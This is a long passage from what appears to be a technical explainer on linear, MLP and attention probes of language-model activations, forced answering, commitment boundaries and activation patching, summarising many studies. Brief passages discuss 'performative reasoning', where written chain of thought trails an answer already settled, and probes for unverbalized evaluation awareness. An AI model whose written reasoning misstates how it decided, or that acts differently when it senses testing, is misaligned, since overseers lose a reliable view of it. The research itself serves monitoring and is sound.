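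A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small neural network with at least one hidden layer. It can learn patterns that a weighted sum can't, such as an outcome that depends on whether two entries have the same sign, but it overfits more easily. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (2025), Dong, Zhou and colleagues found that MLP probes stopped improving before they reached 128 hidden units, and that larger ones could do worse.

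Both kinds usually read a single position. An attention-pooling probe reads them all, using a learned vector q to decide how much each position counts:

aᵢ = exp(q · hᵢ) / Σ exp(q · hⱼ), with the sum over every position j

It then applies a logistic regression to the weighted average Σ aᵢhᵢ. This suits long prompts in which one decisive sentence could appear anywhere, because a plain average would dilute that sentence among thousands of other tokens. However, the tester must process activations from every position, and the probe can more easily rely on individual words in the prompt.

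The choice of token positions can clearly affect a probe's accuracy. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained linear probes to detect concepts in a text, and got an average AUROC of 0.860 from the last token and 0.919 from a plain average over all tokens. The concept was often named in the text, which favours averaging, so a probe that forecasts success may not benefit as much.

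### Success on mathematics and programming problems

Lugoloobi and colleagues applied the procedure to GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort, as well as a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and five smaller Qwen2.5 models. The problems came from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH (harder mathematics), the AMC and AIME competitions, and LiveCodeBench (programming tasks). For most of the mathematics problems, the label was whether the majority of five sampled answers was right.

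They compared the probes with two baselines that used only the text: the length of the question, and TF-IDF, which counts the words in the question and gives rare words more weight. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.845, compared with 0.761 for TF-IDF and 0.68 for length. The activations therefore added useful information, but word counts alone achieved much of this performance. For the general-purpose 1.5-billion-parameter model under greedy decoding, question length beat the linear probe on average, by 0.73 to 0.68.

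The results for GPT-OSS-20B changed with reasoning effort:

| GPT-OSS-20B | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average AUROC on MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| MLP probe, same average | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| TF-IDF, same average | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Linear probe, MATH only | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Linear probe, AMC only | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
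| Success rate on MATH | 86.6% | 91.4% | 92.0% |
| Success rate on AMC | 60.3% | 77.8% | 83.7% |

Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as effort rose, while the model's success rate increased from 86.6% to 92.0%. The MLP probe recovered part of the loss, reaching 0.76 at high effort. They suggest that longer reasoning leaves the information in the activations but makes it harder for a linear probe to read.

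However, the AUROCs are averages over three datasets, while the success rates are for MATH alone, where the linear probe did as well at high effort as at low. Most of the fall in the average comes from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. The model failed two of them at high effort, so that AUROC is based on only 56 pairs of a success and a failure. The MLP's recovery also comes entirely from AIME, since at high effort it did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K. With only two failures, the difference between the probes on AIME could easily be due to chance.

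AMC gives better evidence of a decline because its test set has 2,975 problems. The linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69 as the success rate rose by 23 percentage points. TF-IDF also fell, from 0.69 to 0.63, so the failures that remained at high effort were harder to predict from both the wording and the activations. A possible explanation is that a model that reasons for thousands of tokens has many chances to make or fix a mistake after the probe makes its prediction. The AMC results can't show whether an MLP would help, because the published scores for the two probes are identical to three decimal places at every level of effort, which looks like a copying error.

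### Problems that are hard for people and for the model

The AMC problems also have difficulty ratings based on many students' results. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained separate probes to predict these ratings and the model's own success rate. They scored each probe's predictions with a Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations were 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty. For the model's success rate, they were 0.64 for both Qwen2.5-Math models and fell from 0.58 to 0.40 for GPT-OSS-20B as effort increased.

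Noisy labels may explain part of this gap, because GPT-OSS-20B's success rate on each problem came from only five runs. But the Qwen models' success rates came from 50 runs per problem and were still harder to predict than human difficulty.

A probe trained on human ratings can predict those ratings accurately without reliably predicting the model's failures. At every level of effort, the probe trained on the model's own results predicted the model's failures better than the human ratings did. GPT-OSS-20B also wrote longer answers to problems that students found hard, including many that it reliably solved, so length was a poor sign that an answer was wrong.

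### Choosing which model to run

A service can use a success forecast to choose the cheapest model that is likely to answer correctly. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of five options: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the distilled DeepSeek model, and GPT-OSS-20B at its three levels of effort. Their router runs the prompt through each model and picks the option with the largest value of p̂ − λĉ, where p̂ is the forecast probability of success, ĉ is the normalised cost and λ is the weight given to cost.

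On MATH, the router reached 92.1% accuracy for $12.56 at one setting of λ. Using GPT-OSS-20B at high effort for every problem gave 92.0% for $40.00, so the router saved about 70%. But using medium effort for every problem gave 91.4% for $11.78, about the same saving without a probe. The probes therefore added only about 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, or about 35 of the 5,000 test problems. A router with perfect forecasts would have reached 95.7% for $6.44, so better forecasts could both raise accuracy and lower cost.

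The router had less to offer on GSM8K. Always using Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave 94.5% accuracy for $0.43, and the router needed $0.47 to match it.

### Length, answer choice and correctness

Dong and colleagues tested whether probes could forecast other properties of a response. They used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the corresponding base models, all with greedy decoding. Their MLP probes took the activations from the prompt as input and predicted the response's length, the number of steps in a solution, the animal that would appear in a story, or the option that the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. Another probe predicted whether the answer would be correct, although they call this property "answer confidence".

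Predictions of length and step count correlated strongly with the actual values in the chat models and more weakly in the base models. The other probes did better than chance in both groups. When Dong and colleagues tested the probes on a second dataset for the same task, accuracy fell but mostly stayed above chance. The probes predicted length much better than the models' own estimates did. Those estimates had almost no correlation with actual length in the base models and only a little more in most of the chat models.

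Dong and colleagues describe these results as evidence that models plan their responses, but the prompt alone could explain many of them. One question in their data asks where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are, and one of the options is "populated areas". A classifier given only the text of the question could predict the model's choice. Similarly, a request for a detailed essay usually gets a longer answer than a request for a date. A probe could use such clues to beat chance even if the model had no plan.

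Dong and colleagues also point out that some predictions were poor in the first few layers and improved later, which they take as a sign that the information comes from learned computation. But in a chat model, the last token before the response is the same for every prompt, so its activation can't carry information about the question until attention has moved some of it there. They leave open whether the information their probes read affects the response.

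### From trivia to arithmetic

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained linear probes on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to predict whether each model would answer trivia questions correctly, then applied the probes unchanged to questions on other subjects. AUROC was 0.73 to 0.88 for naming a city's country, 0.68 to 0.83 for birth years of notable people, and 0.59 to 0.77 for Olympic medals.

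The probes also worked on simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.86, but reached only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K's word problems. The difficulty therefore seems to be multi-step problems rather than arithmetic itself. GSM8K activations do contain some information about success, because probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained directly on that dataset mostly scored between 0.63 and 0.78. The two studies aren't fully comparable, though, because Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' models answered 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems correctly, while some of Lugoloobi and colleagues' answered over 90%.

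Whether the probes beat a text-only method depended on the test data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also used a separate OpenAI model to turn each question into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and trained classifiers on these embeddings. On trivia, the classifiers beat the probes for five of the six models. The probes won on most of the new subjects, often by a wide margin, so a comparison on trivia alone would have favored the method that transferred worse.

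Lugoloobi and colleagues' results suggest training probes for mathematics on harder and more varied problems. With GPT-OSS-20B, probes trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73 on GSM8K, about the same as probes trained on GSM8K itself. Probes trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.66 on MATH, compared with about 0.85 for probes trained on MATH.

### When failures are rare

GPT-OSS-20B failed on 8% of MATH prompts at high effort. Suppose a probe for a model with that failure rate flags half of the failures and 20% of the successes. Out of 1,000 prompts, the probe would flag 40 of the 80 failures and 184 of the 920 successes. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, would be 40/224, or about 18%.

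If the scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.72. The linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.855 on MATH at high effort. A probe with that AUROC would catch about 59 of the 80 failures at the same false-alarm rate, but three quarters of its flags would still be wrong.

Test data with a high share of failures can hide this problem. If half of the prompts failed, the original probe would catch 250 failures and raise only 100 false alarms, for a precision of 71%. Dong and colleagues balanced their classes this way, so their accuracy figures would not apply to a service with few failures.

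Low precision may be acceptable if responding to a flag takes few resources. In the example, a flagged prompt is still more than twice as likely to fail as an average one. That could justify sending the 224 flagged prompts to a stronger model, but it would be harder to justify asking a person to review them all.

### Hard prompts and failing runs

A probe that reads only the prompt gives the same score to every run of that prompt. It can therefore estimate how often the model will fail, but it cannot predict which of several sampled runs will fail. The usual way of calculating AUROC hides this limitation because it combines runs of many prompts, so a probe can raise its AUROC by recognising the difficult prompts.

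*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the point with two programming tasks that an AI agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each run by its task's failure rate, without looking at the run itself, has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs but 0.5 within either task.

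On larger collections of agent runs, such a predictor reached an AUROC of up to 0.945. But when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared runs of the same task, methods that used the early part of a run, including probes, mostly scored only 0.50 to 0.55. They estimate that stopping runs early saves resources only once this within-task AUROC reaches about 0.84 to 0.93. A prompt probe is thus better suited to deciding how much computation to give a task than to deciding whether to abandon a run. Probes that read activations during the reasoning can, in principle, distinguish between runs of the same task.

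### Checking what the probe has learned

A simple check is to shuffle the outcomes among the prompts and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. The AUROC on test data should then be close to 0.5. If it is consistently higher, information about the test labels has probably leaked into training.

Control tasks measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that identify a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could learn these tags only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

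A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP's 0.1-point gain on the real task could easily have come from its greater ability to memorise. Reducing it to 10 hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

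*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks don't resemble real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in a real sentence, but the control task gives each word only one tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation.

The method also needs changing for forecasts of success. Most prompts appear only once, so a probe could never predict a new prompt's random label, and the control has to use something that prompts share. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows one way to do this. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning will lead to a correct answer. Activations from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting the position. The researchers also trained probes on real labels shuffled among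 activations at the same position. The original probes' AUROC was higher by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. A tester could likewise shuffle outcomes among problems on the same topic to check whether a probe detects more than the topic.

Text-only baselines test whether a probe adds anything to what the prompt already reveals. In *Why2Speak*, probes applied before the model began reasoning predicted its decision to intervene only modestly better than TF-IDF did. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) uses a stricter comparison, training probes on other models' activations to predict the first model's answers. If those probes do as well as probes on the first model's own activations, the signal probably reflects how hard the question is for models in general, rather than knowledge specific to the first model.

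Even a probe that passes these checks may read information that the model doesn't use. Amnesic probing tests this by removing the information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on the activations of BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They deleted the directions the probe relied on, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

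Removing information about broad parts of speech cut BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions cut it only to 89.7%. BERT seems to use that information. A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label, but removing that information slightly raised BERT's accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. BERT may have used it in earlier layers, since Elazar and colleagues removed it just before the output. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing the same information lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with about 0.3 for random directions.

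If a probe relies on information that the model ignores, that information may no longer correlate with the outcome on new inputs, so the tester also needs to try the probe on new datasets. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes ten probes that predicted, just before a model started reasoning, whether it would produce a certain marker. One probe had an AUROC of 0.931 on a set of reasoning tasks but did worse than chance on WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. The best probe overall had a median AUROC of only 0.661 across four datasets. Training the model further can also make a probe unreliable.

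### A concept the model avoids mentioning

Like the J-lens, a probe may detect something that never appears in the output. Ramnauth and Scassellati asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe scenes. For example, they asked it to describe an arctic environment and told it to include a white bear, told it not to mention one, or gave no instruction about bears. Across 17 concepts, the model named the concept in 48.3% of its responses when told to include it, in 10.0% when given no instruction about it, and in none when told not to mention it.

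At the layer with the largest effect, a probe for the concept gave an average score of 0.67 when the instructions forbade the concept and 0.39 when they didn't mention it. Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded any response that broke the ban, so the probe could detect the forbidden concept in the activations even though it never appeared in the outputs they analysed.

The prompt contains the words "white bear", so the probe could simply be detecting those words. To test this, Ramnauth and Scassellati forbade the concept without naming it, for instance by telling the model not to allude to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The probe's scores still rose, by up to 0.53 compared with prompts that left the concept out. This rules out a probe that only matches exact words, but the probe could still be responding to the prompt's meaning, because the description conveys the concept. The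 ban had at most a slight effect on the responses, which were closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than responses to prompts without it by 0.012 on a similarity scale.

A high score from such a probe could mean that the user asked the model to mention a white bear or told it not to, and these instructions lead to opposite outputs. The probe can't tell the two apart because Ramnauth and Scassellati trained it to recognise texts about the concept. A tester who wants to predict mentions should instead label each training prompt by whether the model's response mentioned the concept, and include prompts that forbid mentioning it.

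## Tracking the final answer while a model reasons

A tester who probes only the prompt makes a forecast before the model starts reasoning. A tester can also make a forecast partway through, using the first part of the chain of thought, which is the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. The tester then predicts the answer the model will eventually give, whether or not it is correct.

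An accurate early forecast could save computing time, because a service could stop the model once its answer was settled. It would also affect how far people can rely on the written reasoning, because if the first few lines settle the answer, the rest is not a record of how the model reached it.

### Three ways to make the forecast

The white-box method is a probe that takes the activations so far as input and gives a probability to each possible answer.

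Forced answering cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer at once. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) sets out the procedure. Suppose the prompt is C and the model has written the reasoning steps R₁ to Rᵢ. The tester adds the marker that normally ends the reasoning, followed by the opening words of an answer, P, such as "Therefore, the final answer is". The model then continues from

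C, R₁, R₂, …, Rᵢ, end marker, P

and produces an answer Aᵢ. Repeating this after every step gives a series A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer without any reasoning. Forced answering needs no activations, so it is a black-box test, although the tester must be able to edit the model's reasoning and needs the logits to get a probability for each answer.

A tester can also give the unfinished reasoning to a second language model, called a monitor, and ask it to predict the first model's final answer.

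### Easy and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared all three methods on two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. They used MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions on 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. Every question has four options. They trained the probes on MMLU-Redux responses cut off at random points and applied them unchanged to GPQA-Diamond.

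Accuracy depended heavily on the type of probe. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, a linear probe that read one token position had an average accuracy of 31.85% over the whole response, compared with about 28% for chance. An attention-pooling probe over all positions so far reached 87.98%, and its average on GPQA-Diamond was 67.77%. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't keep its answer in the activation at every token, so a probe has to find the positions that hold it.

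On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were both accurate from the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor could identify the answer. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at or above 90% throughout. When asked about the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy of all three methods started much lower and improved gradually.

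They summarised the contrast by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning. The figures below are average differences in slope between each method and the monitor:

| Model and dataset | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
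| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A value near zero means that the two accuracies rose at about the same rate, not that they were equal. A probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would also score zero. The contrast between the datasets is much weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, whose value on the hard questions is still about half its value on the easy ones.

The gap on easy questions shows how late the written reasoning reveals the answer, because Boppana and colleagues told the monitor not to solve the question itself and to answer "N/A" until the reasoning leaned towards an option. The gap doesn't measure how much the activations add to the text. A capable model that ignored the reasoning and answered the question itself would often have predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer, since both would usually be right.

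Comparing the probe with forced answering is a better test of what the probe adds, and forced answering did about as well on the large models. When the two methods gave different answers early in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, forced answering was right more often on both datasets. With GPT-OSS-120B, the probe did better on MMLU-Redux and forced answering did better on GPQA-Diamond. The probe had a clear advantage only on smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because they answer poorly when their reasoning is cut off. For a large model, the main benefit of a probe may be that it takes less computation. Once trained, it uses activations the model has already computed, whereas forced answering needs an extra completion at every point the tester checks.

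A service can stop the reasoning when the probe's confidence passes a threshold. Boppana and colleagues report that this saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. With a threshold of 95% on MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 kept 97% of its original accuracy and saved 68% of tokens. With a threshold of 80% on GPQA-Diamond, it also kept 97% of its accuracy and saved 50% of tokens, so the 30% figure presumably reflects a smaller loss of accuracy.

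A probe's high confidence can be temporary. On a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence in an answer based on Python 2 rose to 90%. At step 38, the model corrected its reasoning to account for the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction changed with it.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which the answer settles. They forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning and recorded pᵢ, the model's confidence in its most likely answer after sentence i. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase:

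Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

If confidence starts at 0.20 and goes to 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.92 over four sentences, the boundary is the third sentence, where confidence rises by 0.60.

The evidence for a sudden change is the size of the largest increase. The existence of a boundary proves little, because every chain of reasoning has a largest increase. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest and came after 43% to 68% of the reasoning tokens, depending on the dataset. In a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, it came earlier, after 13% to 23%.

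Scalena and colleagues left out questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and cases where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. Their results therefore don't cover the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found answers at the very start. Scalena and colleagues' results suggest that even when a model needs to reason, it often continues after its answer has settled.

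A tester can identify this boundary only after the reasoning ends, because a later step might bring a larger increase. On mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes had a different answer before the boundary, with an average probability of 0.69, and that answer later changed. Scalena and colleagues therefore trained attention probes to classify each step as having no answer, a temporary answer or the final answer. The training labels came from forced answering, so the probes approximate that method with less compute and inherit its errors.

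On problems from its training dataset, the GPT-OSS-20B probe detected the boundary within two steps in 92% of cases and signalled too early in 6%. On three other datasets, it detected 69% to 97% and signalled too early in 3% to 20%. The Gemma probe did worse on its own training dataset, where it missed the boundary completely in 25% of cases. Stopping GPT-OSS-20B at the first "final" prediction saved 39% of tokens but kept only 89% of its accuracy. Waiting for five "final" predictions in a row saved 26% of tokens and kept 98% of its accuracy.

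Scalena and colleagues also tested whether the text after the boundary affects the answer. They changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition problems and made the model answer again. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95% of cases. When they instead removed the text after the boundary and changed 20% of the numbers before it, the answer stayed the same in only 61%. Changing half the numbers lowered these figures to 72% and 27%.

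The earlier text clearly matters more, but changing half of the later numbers still altered more than a quarter of the answers. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the later steps have little or no influence. The other condition removed the later text, so the test can't show whether those steps would have caught an earlier mistake.

### What a forced answer measures

Forced answering shows what the model would answer if it stopped reasoning now, which may differ from the answer it would give if it continued. In *Why2Speak*, Qwen3-8B decided whether an assistant should speak or stay silent in a group conversation. Without any reasoning, it chose to speak at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Cutting its reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Some of these changes therefore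 come from the disruption itself rather than the loss of the reasoning's content.

The model may also copy an answer that the reasoning already states. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models correct working that ended with a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. A 14-billion-parameter model did so in 30%, and a 32-billion-parameter one in about 1%. If a small model's forced answer stays the same after the text first states an answer, the model could be copying it, so a tester should note where that statement appears.

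Answers sometimes settle late. Garcia found early commitment in fewer than 5% of cases while models were generating their reasoning. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) studied arithmetic with carried digits and counted an answer as settled at a given step only if it was correct there and at every later step. The forced answers usually settled only near the end of the reasoning.

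### An answer before the reasoning

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) studied a single question, whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10, and gave no clear recommendation in the other 6.

Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, to look for the answer before Qwen3-8B wrote it. On activations from just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%), compared with 17% of the time on activations from unrelated prompts. Jo calls this evidence preliminary because the samples are small. The evidence also comes from only one question, one model and one layer.

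The oracle also failed to distinguish runs that ended in walking from runs that ended in driving. It answered "walk" in 10 of the 16 walking runs and five of the six driving runs. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it. But even when the activations covered the written recommendation, the oracle named it correctly in only 11 of the 16 walking runs and three of the six driving runs. Always predicting "walk" would have been right in 95% of the runs with a clear recommendation.

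### The next option or the final answer

Suppose a model is comparing several suspects and is about to write "Perhaps it was Anna". The activation just before "Anna" must contain enough information to produce that name, as the logit lens shows more simply. A probe for the final answer could pick up this information and appear to have detected a decision. The mistake is obvious if the model's final answer is Ben, but if it is Anna, the probe's prediction counts as correct.

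Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two possibilities by training the same kind of probe to predict either the next option the model would mention or its final answer. They used logic puzzles with several candidate answers and kept only runs that ended correctly. They applied the probes just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one.

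At these points, the probes could usually predict which name the model would mention next, but they had little success predicting which name it would choose as its final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was 96.6% for the next mention and 22.1% for the final answer, compared with 23.4% and 18.6% for guessing. For Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracies were 86.7% and 24.0%.

The probe could predict the final answer accurately only when the model was about to write it in its conclusion. In Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer, 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before. It fell back to 38.9% two tokens after the answer. A tester who checked only the last position before the answer might conclude that the model had made its decision, even though the probe could be detecting only the next word.

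In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced the activation before the model mentioned one wrong candidate with an activation from before another. The model then named the second candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, so there was little sign that the activation affected the model's choice. However, Han and colleagues did not decide in advance how small a change would count as no effect.

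Han and colleagues also found a counterexample. They had Qwen3-8B reason about 467 questions from MMLU, the exam collection behind MMLU-Redux, and applied attention probes to all the activations up to each point. At points where the next option mentioned differed from the final answer, the probe for the next mention was 23 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common letter, and the probe for the final answer was 63 points more accurate. The final-answer probe was still 40 points better before the reasoning had referred to any option.

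The probe was also predicting the model's answers rather than solving the questions itself. On the 102 questions Qwen3-8B answered wrongly, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. This is stronger evidence than a high score on questions the model gets right, although some predictions came after the text had begun to favour the wrong option.

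### Why the results differ

The task probably explains much of the difference. A model can answer many MMLU questions from memory, so it may have a likely answer as soon as it has read the question. On the logic puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance when it had to answer directly, which suggests there was no early answer for a probe to find. DeepSeek-R1's results on easy and hard questions fit this explanation.

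*Why2Speak* reports a similar result outside question answering. It used linear probes to predict whether Qwen3-8B would speak or stay silent. On activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the model's reasoning, the probes had an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.68, compared with 0.631 for a classifier that used the words of the prompt. At the end of the reasoning, the probes' AUROC rose to 0.976. By then the model was about to act and the decision might already have appeared in its text, so the rise doesn't show exactly when the decision formed. For a version of the model trained to answer without reasoning, the AUROC was 0.997 at the end of the prompt.

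However, these probes read one position at a time, and an attention probe might have found the decision earlier. Boppana and colleagues' single-position probes were close to chance on responses where attention probes did very well. Han and colleagues may have had the same problem with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation on MMLU-Redux. Their probe read only the last 64 tokens, and a quarter of the way through the reasoning it was 29.4% accurate, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. Boppana and colleagues' probe, which read everything so far, averaged 64.46% over whole responses from the same model. The two figures measure different things, and Han and colleagues set their run aside because one of its controls failed.

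The position where a probe reads activations also matters. The logic-puzzle probes read them just before the model named a wrong candidate, where information about the next word should be strongest. The MMLU probes read them at any point with such a mention in the next 64 tokens, and many of those points were much further away.

The existing experiments can't separate these causes. Han and colleagues tried to run two models on both tasks with the same attention probe, but the probes for the next mention didn't train reliably on the logic puzzles, so the comparison had no usable result.

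### A control for the next mention

A tester can check for this confound at points in the reasoning where the model is about to mention an option that it won't finally choose. The tester trains two probes of the same kind on these points, one to predict the next mention and one to predict the final answer, and compares each with its own baseline. The baselines differ because the next mention is never the final answer at these points, which leaves one fewer option to guess from. If only the next-mention probe beats its baseline, high scores for the final answer elsewhere may come from words that the model is about to write.

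A low score for the final answer also needs checking, since the probe may be too weak to find the answer. Han and colleagues added a small signal for the right answer to the activations and retrained the probe. With the signal at a tenth of its full strength, accuracy on Qwen3.5-4B's puzzles rose from 22.1% to 31.7%, so the probe could detect a signal of that size and form. The model might still store its answer in a form the probe would miss. The tester should also confirm that the probe's error fell during training, because a probe that never learned its task can't show whether the activations contain the answer.

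If the probe's prediction of the final answer passes this control, the probe has found more than the next word, but the model's answer may still change. To check whether it does, the tester can force the model to answer at that point and at every later one, and compare each answer with the probe's prediction. It also helps to include questions on which repeated runs end in different answers, because a probe that tracks the reasoning should begin to separate those runs before the text shows a difference.

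## Using attribution and circuits to predict the effect of a change

A probe can predict an answer from information that the model never uses, so a tester can't use it to predict what would happen if someone removed a sentence from the prompt or disabled part of the network. To predict that, the tester needs to know which parts of the input and the computation the output depends on.

Attribution methods score each part of a model by its contribution to the output. Each score is a prediction that the tester can check by changing the part and seeing whether the output changes as the score implies. To measure that change, the tester needs a single number L for the output, such as the logit of one token or the difference between the logits of two tokens.

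### Gradients

The gradient of L with respect to a number x is the rate at which L changes when x changes slightly. A backward pass, which works through the layers in reverse, gives this rate for every activation at once. A common form of gradient attribution multiplies the rate by the value itself:

attribution(x) = x · ∂L/∂x

If L = 3x + y and x = 2, the gradient with respect to x is 3 and the attribution is 3 × 2 = 6, which is exactly how much L falls when x is set to zero. But a network is nonlinear, so the gradient at one point can poorly predict the effect of a large change.

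Suppose the output is L = min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1. The inputs might be two phrases in a prompt, either of which is enough to make the model refuse. Their sum is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so a slight change to either has no effect and both gradients are zero. Removing either input leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. A tester who trusted the gradients would conclude that neither phrase matters, and removing each phrase in turn would seem to confirm it.

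Integrated gradients, a slower method, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both gradients are 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so a and b each get 0.5. These scores add up to the effect of removing both, but they wrongly imply that removing one would halve the output. No pair of additive scores can correctly predict both the effect of removing one and the effect of removing both, because the effect of removing a depends on whether b is still there.

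### Activation patching

Activation patching measures the effect of a change by making it. Take the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which a model should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). The tester also needs a second prompt that reverses the roles, so that Mary buys the flowers and the answer is "John". The procedure is then:

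1. Run the model on the original prompt and record L, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
2. Run it on the second prompt and store the activations.
3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one component, such as one attention head at one position, with the stored one.
4. Record L again and subtract the original value.

If L drops from 3 to 0.5, the component's effect is −2.5, so the component carried much of the information about who receives the flowers. The tester repeats this over many pairs of prompts and averages the effects.

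The result is exact for the swap that the tester made, but each component needs its own run. In a small model with 144 attention heads, patching each head at each position of a 15-token prompt takes 2,160 runs. Patching one component at a time also misses backups, as in the min(1, a + b) example. Finding them requires patching components together, and 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and even more groups of three.

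Backups of this kind may be common. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku produced its outputs and found several pathways working in parallel on almost every prompt studied.

### Faster approximations

Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. It multiplies the change in each component's activation n by the gradient at the original activation:

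estimated effect = (n from the second prompt − n from the original) · ∂L/∂n

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. It assumes that L changes at a constant rate between the original activation and the new one, so it fails when that rate varies.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared these estimates with real activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. For the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006, so the estimates were practically useless there.

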